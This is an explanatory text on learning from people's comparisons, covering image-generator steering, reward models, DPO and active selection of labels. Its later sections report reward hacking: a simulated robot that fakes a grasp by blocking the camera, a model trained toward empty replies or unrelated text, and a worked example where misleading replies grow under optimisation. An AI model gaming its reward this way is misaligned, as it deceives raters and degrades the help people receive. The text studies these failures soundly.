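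The starting point matters most when good outputs occupy a small part of the search space. Suppose the target is 0.8 and utility is a narrow peak, 3·exp(−r²/0.02), where r is the distance from the target. Outputs at 0.3 and 0.4 then differ in utility by only 0.001, so with k = 1 the rater's choice between them is almost random. In the ideal-point model with k = 10, the same rater would pick 0.4 with probability 0.71, because utility in that model rises towards the target from everywhere. How well a search can recover from a poor start therefore depends on whether people can reliably say which of two bad images is less bad. If they cannot, the program needs a better first guess, from a written description or from earlier users, before choices can help.

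## Steering image generators by repeated choices

To search for Alice's street, a program must be able to turn any point in its search space into a picture. The designer's choice of space determines which pictures the search can reach and how many answers it needs.

### Adjusting a few attributes of a face

PrefGen (Helbling et al., 2023) edits faces generated by StyleGAN2, which converts a list of numbers called a latent vector into a realistic portrait. Raters can't interpret the individual numbers, so PrefGen searches a small set of attributes and converts their values into a latent vector.

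For age and the angle of the head, a neural network learns this conversion from faces with known attributes. For anger and red hair, PrefGen uses CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. To measure anger, it subtracts the vector for "a person with a neutral expression" from the vector for "a person with an angry expression" and checks how closely the face's vector lines up with the resulting direction. To produce a face with a given amount of anger, it adjusts the latent vector in small steps until the measurement matches that amount, with a penalty for turning the face into a different person.

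PrefGen chooses queries by Canal and colleagues' mean-cut rule, which puts the cut between the two faces through the posterior mean and across the posterior's widest direction. One version generates random pairs and keeps the pair that scores best under this rule. It works less well as the posterior narrows, because even the best pair's cut then tends to miss the mean by a large distance relative to the posterior's size. Because the generator can produce any face, the other version places the two faces at equal distances on either side of the mean, along the widest axis. Info-Synth places them the same way, but PrefGen does not adjust the distance between the faces to the noise level.

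Helbling and colleagues tested these versions with a simulated rater that always picked the face closer to a randomly drawn target. Each of the 20 trials had 30 queries, and the main test searched two attributes, age and left-right pose. They measured the share of a large random sample of attribute vectors that were closer to the target than the program's estimate was. The last column converts these shares into a rough distance from the target, with each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1.

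| Method | Vectors closer than the estimate | Rough distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that predicts the target from the answers | 13.3% | 0.21 |
| Random pairs | 5.7% | 0.14 |
| Best of many random pairs | 0.145% | 0.02 |
| Pair on either side of the mean | 0.003% | 0.003 |

Random pairs with a proper posterior did better than the neural network, which was adapted from an earlier system for generating images from comparisons. Placing the pair directly, instead of at random, made the estimate far more accurate. In theory, halving the range with each of 15 reliable answers per attribute would do better still, narrowing each attribute to about a 30,000th of its range. PrefGen is less accurate than that, presumably because it sets the noise constant k to 10, which allows for mistakes that this rater never makes.

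A second test added Gaussian noise to the difference in squared distance that decides the rater's choice. As the noise increased, accuracy fell gradually and the posterior widened, as it should when answers are less reliable. However, Helbling and colleagues refitted k for each noise level using about 1,000 simulated comparisons with known targets, far more than a real rater would answer before a 30-question search. The test therefore supports the method when the noise level is known, but it doesn't show what happens when k is wrong.

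Both tests used simulated answers instead of human ones. Helbling and colleagues defend this by saying that people can interpret the attributes. That is reasonable for head angle, but less so for anger. The method uses comparisons because people lack a shared scale for anger, but the program's own scale comes from CLIP. If a rater sees anger differently, equal steps on that scale will not look equal to them, and the program will misjudge which face is closer to the target. Helbling and colleagues acknowledge that a straight direction in CLIP's space may not capture the intensity of an attribute.

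### Planning the questions in advance

A search can also vary the words of a prompt. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) builds four prompts at a time in six steps. The first step sets the subject, such as a photo of a gate, and the others add phrases for ambience, style, composition, lighting and detail. After each step, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes an image from each partial prompt, and the rater picks the best image, so one round gives six choices. The method, ED-PBRL, assumes that utility is linear in the 768 numbers CLIP uses to represent a prompt.

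The method applies optimal design theory to choices among several options. For two options, the Fisher information is P(1 − P)·z·zᵀ, where z is the difference between their features. For four options, it is the covariance of their features, weighted by each option's probability of being chosen. These probabilities depend on the rater's weights, which are unknown before the first answer. Schacht and colleagues therefore set every probability to one quarter, so the information depends only on how widely the four options' features are spread.

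Suppose there are two features, and the four options sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The options have a variance of 0.25 in each feature, so one choice provides information about both. Two options one unit apart in the first feature also have a variance of 0.25 in that feature, but none in the second. In this approximation, the benefit of showing four options is that one choice can test several directions at once.

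Scoring every possible prompt would take far too long, because a vocabulary of 5,000 phrases, divided evenly among the six steps, allows about 3 × 10¹⁷ prompts. ED-PBRL instead optimises four recipes, one for each image in a query. A recipe gives the probability of using each phrase at each step, so four recipes require about 20,000 numbers. ED-PBRL calculates which phrases would currently add the most information, shifts the recipes slightly towards them, and repeats this 100 times. Because the objective is concave, the process approaches the best possible plan and cannot get stuck at a worse local optimum. The full calculation takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of this size.

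The best plan depends on which uncertainties matter. Fifty rounds give 300 choices, which carry at most 600 bits, or less than one bit for each of the 768 weights. The plan therefore aims to estimate differences in utility between phrases of the same category, rather than every weight equally well, because the program will later have to choose between these phrases.

The plan is informative but not adaptive. Every rater gets queries from the same recipes, and earlier answers don't change later questions. The images can therefore be ready before the rater arrives, but the rater keeps getting queries about styles they have already rejected. Schacht and colleagues describe an adaptive variant that would collect a batch of answers, replace the one-quarter probabilities with estimates, and calculate a new plan, but their reported results come from the fixed plan.

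In the first test, simulated raters had weights equal to CLIP's vector for a sentence, such as one about warm colours and bright sunshine. Over 25 runs, planned queries recovered these weights more accurately than random prompts did. These raters fitted the linear model exactly, so the test evaluates the planning but not whether the model is accurate.

In the second test, the rater was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which received a description of one of ten styles and picked the image that matched it best. After 50 rounds, weights estimated from planned queries predicted 60.4 per cent of its choices in held-out queries, compared with 51.1 per cent for weights estimated from random queries and 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy with planned queries was near 60 per cent after ten rounds, while accuracy with random queries was lower with fewer answers.

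This is weak evidence that planning helps. The difference ranged from a gain of 28 percentage points for the cyberpunk style to a loss of 23 points for forests, and planned queries did worse in three of the ten styles. The average gain is less than twice its standard error across styles, so chance could account for it. Each method was also tested on held-out queries of its own kind, which may favor planned queries because they show images that differ more, and choices between such images may be easier to predict.

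The rater in this test also had the target in words, but a person who could write "futuristic style with advanced technologies" would just add it to the prompt. Schacht and colleagues did try the method on one participant who liked green landscapes, but they present the outcome only as pictures. They also developed a version without a fixed vocabulary, in which four small language models learn to write prompts that differ as much as possible. The trained models produced four distinct groups of prompts, which shows that the planning works with free text but not that it helps find anyone's preference.

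### Warping the image inside the generator

MultiBO, a system by Rajagopalan and colleagues, takes over when rewording the prompt no longer helps. It keeps the prompt fixed and changes how the generator carries it out. The generator, a diffusion model called SDXL, starts with random noise and removes it over 50 steps to produce an image. The unfinished image consists of roughly 16,000 numbers, far too many to search directly.

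MultiBO therefore changes the generator's self-attention layers, in which each patch of the unfinished image draws on other patches. Two sets of vectors determine which patches draw on which, and so affect the layout, while a third carries colour and texture. MultiBO warps all three as if they were pictures. It can shift, rotate, slant or scale them as a whole, and then bend them locally by moving nine grid points. The overall transformation takes six numbers and the grid points take 18, so each warp needs 24.

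MultiBO applies the warp in the middle and later layers, because changing the early layers destroyed the resemblance to the starting image and changing only the last ones had little visible effect. It warps only during the first fifth of the steps, because warping for too long pushes the generator towards unnatural images.

In each round, the rater sees four images and picks the one closest to the target, or several if they seem equally good. The program fits a Gaussian process to the choices and uses expected improvement to find one promising warp. It places the four new options along the line between this warp and the best one so far, then shifts each option at random, mostly in directions where the estimated utility changes fastest. This takes much less computation than optimising four options jointly, and the random shifts keep the options from looking alike when the promising warp is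 close to the current best.

The targets were existing images from public collections of prompts, and each search lasted 50 rounds. Rajagopalan and colleagues measured the results with CLIP similarity and LPIPS. CLIP similarity compares the general content of two images and is 1 for identical ones. LPIPS is a distance that is more sensitive to local structure, and it is 0 for identical images. They also replaced the person with automatic scorers. Two compared each image with the target, and four scored only general appeal, with no information about the target.

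| What guided the search | What was searched | CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's choices | Warps | 0.936 | 0.550 |
| CLIP similarity to the target | Warps | 0.925 | 0.648 |
| LPIPS distance to the target | Warps | 0.911 | 0.592 |
| Four scorers of general appeal | Warps | 0.879–0.888 | 0.641–0.647 |
| A person's choices | 100 dimensions of the unfinished image | 0.801 | 0.673 |
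| The target itself, at every step | The whole unfinished image | 0.981 | 0.196 |

A person's choices led to better results than either automatic comparison with the target, even on the metric that the comparison used. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice things the metrics miss, which may be true but doesn't fully explain this result. A scorer that uses CLIP similarity always picks the image with the higher CLIP similarity, so a person can't choose better on that metric. The person's choices may have produced a smoother utility that was easier to search, or the difference of 0.011 may be chance. The larger advantage in LPIPS over the search that used CLIP is more convincing, because CLIP is fairly insensitive to exact layout.

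Thirty outside volunteers then compared results from eight methods and picked the two closest to the target. The results steered by a person had a win rate of 71 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the same search scored by LPIPS. The volunteers agreed with each other fairly strongly. This is good evidence that the choices brought the images visibly closer to their targets. But the volunteers judged only finished images, and Rajagopalan and colleagues do not state how many people steered the searches. A few attentive raters who could look up the target may have done better than Alice could from memory.

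The number of images in each query also mattered. With two images instead of four, 50 rounds reached a CLIP similarity of only 0.81 and an LPIPS distance of 0.68. But the rater looked at only 100 images instead of 200, so 100 rounds of pairs would have been a fairer comparison. Six images gave an LPIPS distance of 0.54, hardly better than four, while ten gave 0.64. Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute the worse result with ten images to raters choosing less reliably from too many options.

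Some searches stalled before reaching the target, partly because the rater had to choose among images that were equally good or equally bad, so the answers carried little information. Rajagopalan and colleagues also suspect that 50 rounds were sometimes too few and that warps could not make all the necessary changes. They propose starting future searches from an existing reward model, which might help with the first two problems but would not expand the range of changes a warp can make.

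### How much depends on the search space

Much of MultiBO's result in this experiment came from its search space. Searches guided by scorers of general appeal, which had no information about the target, still ended with a CLIP similarity of about 0.88. The starting images already resembled the targets, and warps apparently preserve most of that resemblance. A person who knew the target but searched 100 dimensions of the unfinished image reached only 0.80. Replacing the scorers with a person in MultiBO's search space improved CLIP similarity from about 0.88 to 0.94 and LPIPS from about 0.64 to 0.55.

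The lower bound on queries helps to explain this. Fifty picks of one image from four carry at most 100 bits, which can locate a target to within about 3 per cent of each feature's range only if there are 34 dimensions or fewer. A warp with 24 numbers is within this limit, while a space of 100 dimensions exceeds it. The number of dimensions may not be the whole explanation, because the two spaces also contain different kinds of change. Moving along an arbitrary direction in the unfinished image can alter many things at once, whereas a warp mostly keeps the objects and rearranges them.

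The disadvantage of a small space is that the rater cannot reach a target outside it, however many questions they answer. PrefGen can adjust the age and pose of a face, but it cannot change the nose unless the nose is one of its attributes. ED-PBRL can combine only the phrases in its vocabulary, except in the version with free text. If Alice's street had a church at the end and the starting image has none, MultiBO would have to make one by stretching and moving what is already in the image, which is unlikely to work.

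The posterior does not reflect this, because anything that is the same in every image, like the missing dog in the earlier example, does not affect the rater's choices. A program could locate two attributes of a face to within 0.003, with almost no uncertainty, and its best face could still be 0.5 from the target because it never varies a third attribute. A narrow posterior therefore shows only that the program has found the best point in its search space.

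The experiments treat this risk differently. PrefGen's simulated targets always lay inside the search space, as did the sentences behind ED-PBRL's first test. MultiBO's test is more realistic because its targets were not limited to images that a warp could produce. Guiding SDXL directly with the target reduced the LPIPS distance to 0.196, compared with 0.550 using choices, so the generator itself could come much closer to the target. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the warps and how much to the limited number of answers. A test that gave the program direct access to the target but allowed it to use only warps could separate the two.

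If the rater reports that the best image has stopped improving, a practical system could switch to a different kind of change, for example from warps to new words in the prompt.

### Learning a distribution of good outputs

The methods so far look for one best image. But some people need a varied set of illustrations, and the rater who likes the street both at noon and at dusk has two favourites. In these cases, a program can instead learn a probability distribution over images that gives more probability to those the rater prefers.

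To link such a distribution to choices, these methods assume that utility is the logarithm of the probability. With k = 1, the Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)),

where p is the distribution the program wants to learn. If the rater picks A over B three times in four, A should appear three times as often as B.

A program can sample from this distribution without estimating utility. It starts with a current image, proposes a new one, shows both to the rater, and makes the rater's choice the current image for the next query. Over many queries, the program visits each image in proportion to its probability, as long as it is as likely to propose image B when A is current as it is to propose A when B is current.

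To see why, take three images with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the first is current and the program proposes the second, the rater switches with probability 30/(60 + 30), or one third. If the second is current and the program proposes the first, the rater switches with probability two thirds. If the process spends 60 per cent of its time on the first image and 30 per cent on the second, the rater switches equally often in both directions, because 0.6 × 1/3 and 0.3 × 2/3 are both 0.2. The same holds for the other pairs, so the share of time spent on each image stays constant.

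*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) credits Sanborn and Griffiths (2007) with using choices in this way, and applies the idea to models that process both images and text. One of these models acts as the rater, and the program changes one control of an image generator at a time. Each query can reuse one image from the previous query, so a pass through four controls requires five new images instead of eight. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to shift the distribution of a whole generative model. It applies the shift repeatedly, starting from an existing model, and the number of repetitions determines how far the result moves from the original.

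Such a process uses many queries. By design, it sometimes returns to mediocre images, and it does not use the result of one comparison to infer anything about similar images. This is acceptable for an automated rater, but Alice would quickly lose patience.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, instead learn the distribution from a fixed set of answers. They show pairs of randomly drawn options and look at how the winners are distributed. Good options win often, so the winners cluster around them, but less than they should. In the example with three images, the program would draw both options of each pair at random, with equal probability for every image.

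| Image | Distribution to learn | Share of winners |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 45% |
| Second | 30% | 35% |
| Third | 10% | 20% |

The distribution of winners is too flat because the best image can win only when it is shown, and the worst sometimes wins by luck or because it is paired with itself. An earlier method corrected this by raising the winners' distribution to a constant power. Mikkola and colleagues prove that the right correction varies from image to image.

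Their result concerns the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of a distribution and points towards more probable outputs. Let P be the probability that output x beats a random opponent x′. The winners' distribution at x is proportional to the average of P over all opponents. Under the logistic model with k = 1, the slope of P is P(1 − P) times the slope of log p. Dividing one average by the other gives

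slope of log p = τ(x) · slope of log p_w, with τ(x) = average of P / average of P(1 − P),

where p_w is the distribution of winners. For an output that beats every opponent half the time, τ is 0.5/0.25 = 2. For one that beats every opponent nine times in ten, it is 0.9/0.09 = 10. The winners therefore understate the slope most severely near the best outputs, where a constant correction would leave the estimate too flat.

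The program trains a small diffusion model on the winners and losers to estimate the score of p_w, then estimates τ from the same comparisons. To produce a sample, it starts from a random point and takes many small steps in the corrected direction, adding random noise to each. The noise spreads the samples over the whole distribution so they don't all gather at one peak. With simulated experts, Mikkola and colleagues learned complex distributions from hundreds to thousands of comparisons. In one example with two features, samples from a model trained on 200 comparisons matched the true distribution well.

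Both approaches assume that a rater's inconsistency shows how much probability an output should get. This assumption is harder to defend for taste than for beliefs. If a rater had the same utilities as in the example but answered more reliably, with k = 2, the first method would show the three images 78, 20 and 2 per cent of the time, although the rater likes them as much as before. A rater who only slightly prefers dusk to noon but always picks it would hardly ever see noon, even if both were acceptable. Mikkola and colleagues accept that recovering the exact distribution requires knowing the type and level of the noise.

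The method also assumes that the program draws both options independently from a known distribution. If the program chose each pair based on earlier answers, some outputs would win often just because it showed them often. An adaptive version would have to correct for this before treating the winners as evidence of the rater's preferences.

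## Training language models and agents on queried preferences

The image searches leave the generator's weights unchanged, but training a robot to do backflips or a chatbot to give helpful answers changes the model's weights. Raters' choices therefore have to serve as the specification, even for positions and conversations that no rater has judged.

### Fitting a reward model

In the standard method, developers first fit a reward model to the choices, then use it to train the generator by reinforcement learning. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

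The first stage uses the logistic choice model. If the network assigns utilities r(A) and r(B) to outputs A and B, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is logistic(r(A) − r(B)). Each recorded choice adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability to the total loss. If the rater picks A, this adds 0.31 when r(A) is one unit higher than r(B) and 1.31 when it is one unit lower. Minimising the total loss is again maximum likelihood estimation, but it estimates the network's weights instead of a target's position.

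In the second stage, the generator tries to score well without moving too far from where it started. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the quantity to maximise as the average over prompts x and responses y of

r(x, y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the outputs of the new model, and β sets how heavily it counts. The best possible model under this objective is

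π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives a polite reply 20 per cent of the time and a curt one 80 per cent, and the polite reply has a utility one unit higher. Training with β = 1 raises the share of polite replies to 40 per cent, β = 0.5 raises it to 65 per cent, and β = 0.1 almost eliminates curt replies. Without the penalty, the model would put all its probability on the single output with the highest score.

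### Training on the choices directly

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. Solving the last formula for the utility gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x),

so a trained model already implies a utility for every response, apart from a constant for each prompt. The image methods for learning a distribution treated utility as the logarithm of an output's probability. DPO treats it as the logarithm of how much more probable the output has become since training began.

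A choice compares two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels, as any constant does in the logistic model. If the rater preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−log logistic(β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))),

averaged over all recorded choices. Before training, both ratios are 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is one half, and the loss is 0.69. Training reduces the loss by making the winner more probable relative to the loser. The constant β determines how far the model must move to fit a preference. To predict that raters pick the winner 73 per cent of the time, the odds between the two responses must change by a factor of 2.7 if β = 1, but by a factor of 22,000 if β = 0.1.

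Most datasets contain a single answer for each pair, so the recorded preference looks unanimous, and the DPO loss keeps falling however extreme the odds become. A variant called identity preference optimisation avoids this by aiming for a fixed difference of 1 between the two terms. The DPO loss also depends only on the winner's probability relative to the loser's. If training halves the winner's probability and quarters the loser's, the loss falls, and the freed probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Raheja and Pochhi call this likelihood displacement and attribute it to the limits of a fixed dataset.

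### The simulated backflip

Researchers applied the two-stage method to large neural networks before they applied it to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 queries to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. Each query showed two clips, each one to two seconds long, and answering all 900 took less than an hour. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, and it produced a less elegant flip. The researchers answered the backflip queries themselves, so the raters knew the system well.

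The robot's practice, the raters' comparisons and the reward model's training all ran at the same time. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores was the clip's utility in the logistic model. An answer of "equally good" counted as half a win for each clip. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This kept every predicted probability between 5 and 95 per cent, which limited how much one careless click on an easy query could distort the fit.

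The program chose queries using an ensemble of reward networks, usually three, each trained on a different random sample of the answers so far. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most, a substitute for information gain that takes less computation. If all the networks predict an even split, the variance is zero, so the rule avoids pairs of clips that merely look alike. If the three networks predict 10, 50 and 90 per cent chances that the first clip is preferred, the answer should show which prediction is closest.

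Christiano and colleagues compared random queries with queries chosen because the reward networks disagreed most about them, using 700 simulated answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. The researchers call the rule a crude approximation. Networks trained on overlapping answers may make the same mistakes, and the clips they disagree on may be unusual ones that matter little for the task.

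On standard robot tasks, training on 700 answers to preference queries brought the robots close to the performance they reached when trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as error-free simulated ones to equally useful. The exception was one task where human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

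Nine hundred answers contain at most 900 bits, too few to determine every weight of a neural network. Hopper could learn anyway because many settings of the weights rank backflips in the same order. But those settings can rank movements that no clip showed differently, and the answers provide no basis for choosing among them.

### Which pairs to label for a language model

Reward models for chatbots need far more answers, often from paid experts, so developers have a strong reason to choose the pairs carefully. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) consider prompts with two responses each. The program may query raters about any pair, more than once if necessary, and must produce a reward model that, with probability at least 1 − δ, predicts the preferred response in every pair. They assume that utility is linear in the features of a response, with unknown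 weights θ.

They prove that any method that can guarantee this needs, on average, at least

ln(1/(2.4δ)) · min over λ, max over θ′ of 1 / Σᵢ λᵢ·KLᵢ(θ, θ′)

labels. Here λᵢ is the share of labels spent on pair i, θ′ is any set of weights that would reverse at least one preference, and KLᵢ is the average evidence against θ′ from one answer about pair i. The labels must provide enough evidence to rule out every such θ′, including the one that they test least.

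The bound is easy to calculate when each pair depends on its own feature. For example, nine of ten pairs might have log-odds of 1, so that raters pick the better response 73 per cent of the time, while the tenth has log-odds of 0.1, so that they pick it 52.5 per cent of the time. With δ = 0.05, each of the nine needs at least 19 labels and the tenth needs about 1,700, for a total of about 1,870. Dividing the labels equally would take about 17,000, because every pair would need as many as the hardest one.

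Standard optimal design ignores this difference because it considers only how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose the estimated log-odds are 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another. Optimal design favours the first pair, where the uncertainty is larger. But its whole interval lies above zero, so the program already knows which response raters prefer. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

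uncertainty − |estimated log-odds|,

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

Their other algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it calculates how to divide the next labels, collects them, and drops the pairs whose preference is now clear. The leading term in its label count matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms, provided no preference is too one-sided. If log-odds can reach 5, the gap between the two can grow by a factor of about 19. The guarantee also requires the algorithm to repeat all its queries at the end, because the proof fails if earlier answers influenced the choice of queries. The version that Zhao and Jun tested reuses its labels instead.

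These algorithms seek out near-ties because their goal is to predict every pair correctly. A search for a target should instead avoid comparing outputs that the rater can't tell apart. In the example, nine tenths of the labels go to a pair where raters barely care which response they get. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine distinctions as well as identify the best response. But a mistake on a near-tie reduces utility only slightly, and they leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

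### Active against random selection

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on recorded human choices between chatbot responses. They kept a language model, Gemma 2 2B, fixed and trained only a linear reward on its internal features, adding labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods with the same number of labels. They then used each reward model to pick the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher scores to the picks made using the algorithm at all three label budgets, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

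In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also report needing less labelled data. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models write responses, and an ensemble of reward networks estimates each response's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program selects two responses, a large language model judges which is better, and the program updates the networks with the result. Datasets built with the best selection methods trained models at least as well as existing datasets did, with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. These methods also beat choosing pairs at random, which takes the same number of judgements per prompt.

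These methods select pairs that probably differ a lot in quality. DeltaUCB, for example, picks the pair with the largest quality difference that the uncertainty still allows. This is almost the opposite of Zhao and Jun's rule, and it often produces queries with little information gain, because the program can already guess the answer. It may work because training uses each pair as an example to imitate and an example to avoid, as well as evidence about the rater. A pair with a clear difference is more useful for this than a near-tie, even when the answer is predictable.

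*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports a null result for a similar rule. The model being trained wrote all the candidate responses, and a judge labelled new pairs throughout DPO. The active method picked the prompts the model was least certain about, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied utility. Random selection used the same number of labels. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 pairs in each setting. The table shows the results for harmlessness, averaged over three models with three runs each. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The last two columns give the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

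| Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 70% | +0.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Skywork | 71% | 69% | +0.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Beaver | 67% | 75% | −3.6 points | −0.3 points |
| DeBERTa | 84% | 97% | −9.7 points | −1.1 points |

With GPT-5-mini and Skywork, the stronger judges, random selection did at least as well as active selection on win rate. Active selection looks better with the other two judges, but mainly because some of the random runs collapsed while others were fine. With random selection, for instance, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12 points under DeBERTa, with a standard deviation of 14 across three runs. Active selection may therefore protect fragile models from bad runs, but it took 20 times as long per round of queries and training (181 seconds instead of 9).

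The different pools of responses could explain much of the disagreement with Melikidze and colleagues. Thirty models of different sizes write responses of very uneven quality, so a program can gain a lot by choosing which ones to compare. Several responses from one small model are more alike, so a random pair is nearly as useful as any other. However, no experiment has varied the pool while keeping the selection rule fixed, and the null result covers only one active method. The cost of labels also matters, because three extra minutes of computing is expensive compared with an automated judgement but may be cheap compared with a specialist doctor's.

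### Asking in words instead

Both the active and the random methods only let the rater choose between given options. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model can write any question for the user. GPT-4 uses the conversation so far to write the next question, such as what hobbies the user enjoys and why. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 then uses the whole conversation to predict the user's judgement of new cases. The conversation serves as the specification, and the model's weights don't change.

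Li and colleagues tested this with 388 participants, who each spent five minutes describing which news articles they like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. Participants then judged 16 to 54 test cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's answers and how quickly that probability rose during the conversation.

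Open-ended questions gave significantly better predictions than prompts written by the participants in the news and email tasks, and did about as well in the moral task. In the news task, they also gave better predictions than asking participants to label real articles. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so. The questions also raised points participants had not thought of. Participants who answered questions made similar judgements to those who wrote prompts, so the questions did not appear to change what people wanted.

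The email result is weaker than it sounds, because open-ended questions did not significantly improve on predictions made without asking the participant anything. The study's example-based methods also asked about one item at a time, not pairs, so it does not show that asking questions works better than having participants choose between two outputs.

An open-ended question could bring up the missing dog from the earlier example. But Alice may not know why one picture of her street looks wrong, whereas Li and colleagues chose tasks in which people can explain their preferences when asked the right question.

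### When raters judge appearances

Raters can judge only what they see, whatever the form of the query. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. Raters preferred these clips because the robot appeared to be holding the object, though it wasn't.

The reward model correctly predicted what raters would choose, so it made no mistake in the ordinary sense, and more answers would not have helped. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same from the camera's position, a rater chooses between them at random, and the logistic model correctly assigns them the same utility. As with the missing dog, the difference between touching and not touching the object never affects a choice. If the fake grasp is easier to perform, training favours it.

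OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth. It didn't change the method of learning from their answers. The fix worked because someone noticed the trick and knew which cue was missing. Both are harder when the output is a long argument or a large program.

### Optimising against a flawed reward

A reward model can also misjudge outputs that raters would judge correctly. Such errors may be rare among the starting model's outputs, but training makes them common because it increases the probability of outputs with high scores.

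Suppose a starting model gives an ordinary reply 90 per cent of the time, a good reply 9.9 per cent and a misleading reply 0.1 per cent. Their true utilities are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the misleading reply a score of 2. The table applies the formula for the best model at different strengths of optimisation, 1/β.

| 1/β | KL from starting model | Average score | Average true utility | Misleading replies |
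|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 12% |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.22 | −0.06 | 32% |
| 5 | 4.18 | 1.56 | −0.78 | 59% |

At first, the score and the true utility rise together, because the model mostly replaces ordinary replies with good ones. Later, the model mostly gives the misleading reply, and the score keeps rising while the true utility falls below its starting value. Raheja and Pochhi describe the same pattern for language models. As KL divergence grows, the reward model's score rises steadily while true quality peaks and then declines, so a developer who watches only the score will miss the peak.

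In an extreme case from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Gemma-2B's replies to 16 test prompts became shorter and shorter as it trained on the judgements of Beaver, a reward model designed for safety.

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 |

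By the end of training, the model gave only empty replies, which Beaver scored above the starting model's replies more than 70 per cent of the time. The score made some sense because an empty reply is harmless, but it did not reflect anything else that users want. Another model, trained with DeBERTa, learned to answer with unrelated text, such as a claim about an election in reply to a question about naphthalene.

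Benchmark accuracy shows a similar problem on a larger scale. DeBERTa, chosen as a deliberately weak judge, produced both the highest win rates in the earlier table and the largest losses of accuracy. A win rate of 97 per cent or more can therefore be a warning sign. However, benchmarks do not measure what raters want, and a model could lose a few points on them while becoming more pleasant to use. The empty replies are better evidence because they are plainly useless.

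The KL penalty limits this damage by keeping the model close to outputs that raters have seen. In the example, a β of 0.5 would stop the model near the peak. But choosing β well requires a measure of true quality, which the reward model was supposed to provide. DPO applies the penalty only indirectly. Its loss assumes that the model is optimal under some KL penalty, but nothing keeps the model near its starting point during training.

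### Whether fresh queries repair the reward

The natural remedy is to keep querying raters about the model's current outputs, so that if training makes a hidden error common, they will see it and can correct it. In the example above, 900 pairs of replies from the starting model would contain about two misleading ones. After training at 1/β = 3, another 900 pairs would contain about 220. If raters recognise them and the reward model learns their true utility of −2, retraining at the same strength raises the average true utility from 0.36 to 0.69.

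Christiano and colleagues found good evidence for this reply. The program performed poorly when they collected all the answers at the start of training. In the game Pong, the reward model sometimes learned that losing points is bad but not that scoring is good, and the program played endless rallies. It had moved to situations that the early clips did not cover. Asking throughout training prevented such failures.

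Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem by Song and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. It compares DPO on a fixed dataset with reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs. To guarantee the best result, DPO needs a dataset that covers the responses of every model that training might produce, while reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best model's responses. Some developers therefore alternate between generating new pairs with the current model and running DPO on them.

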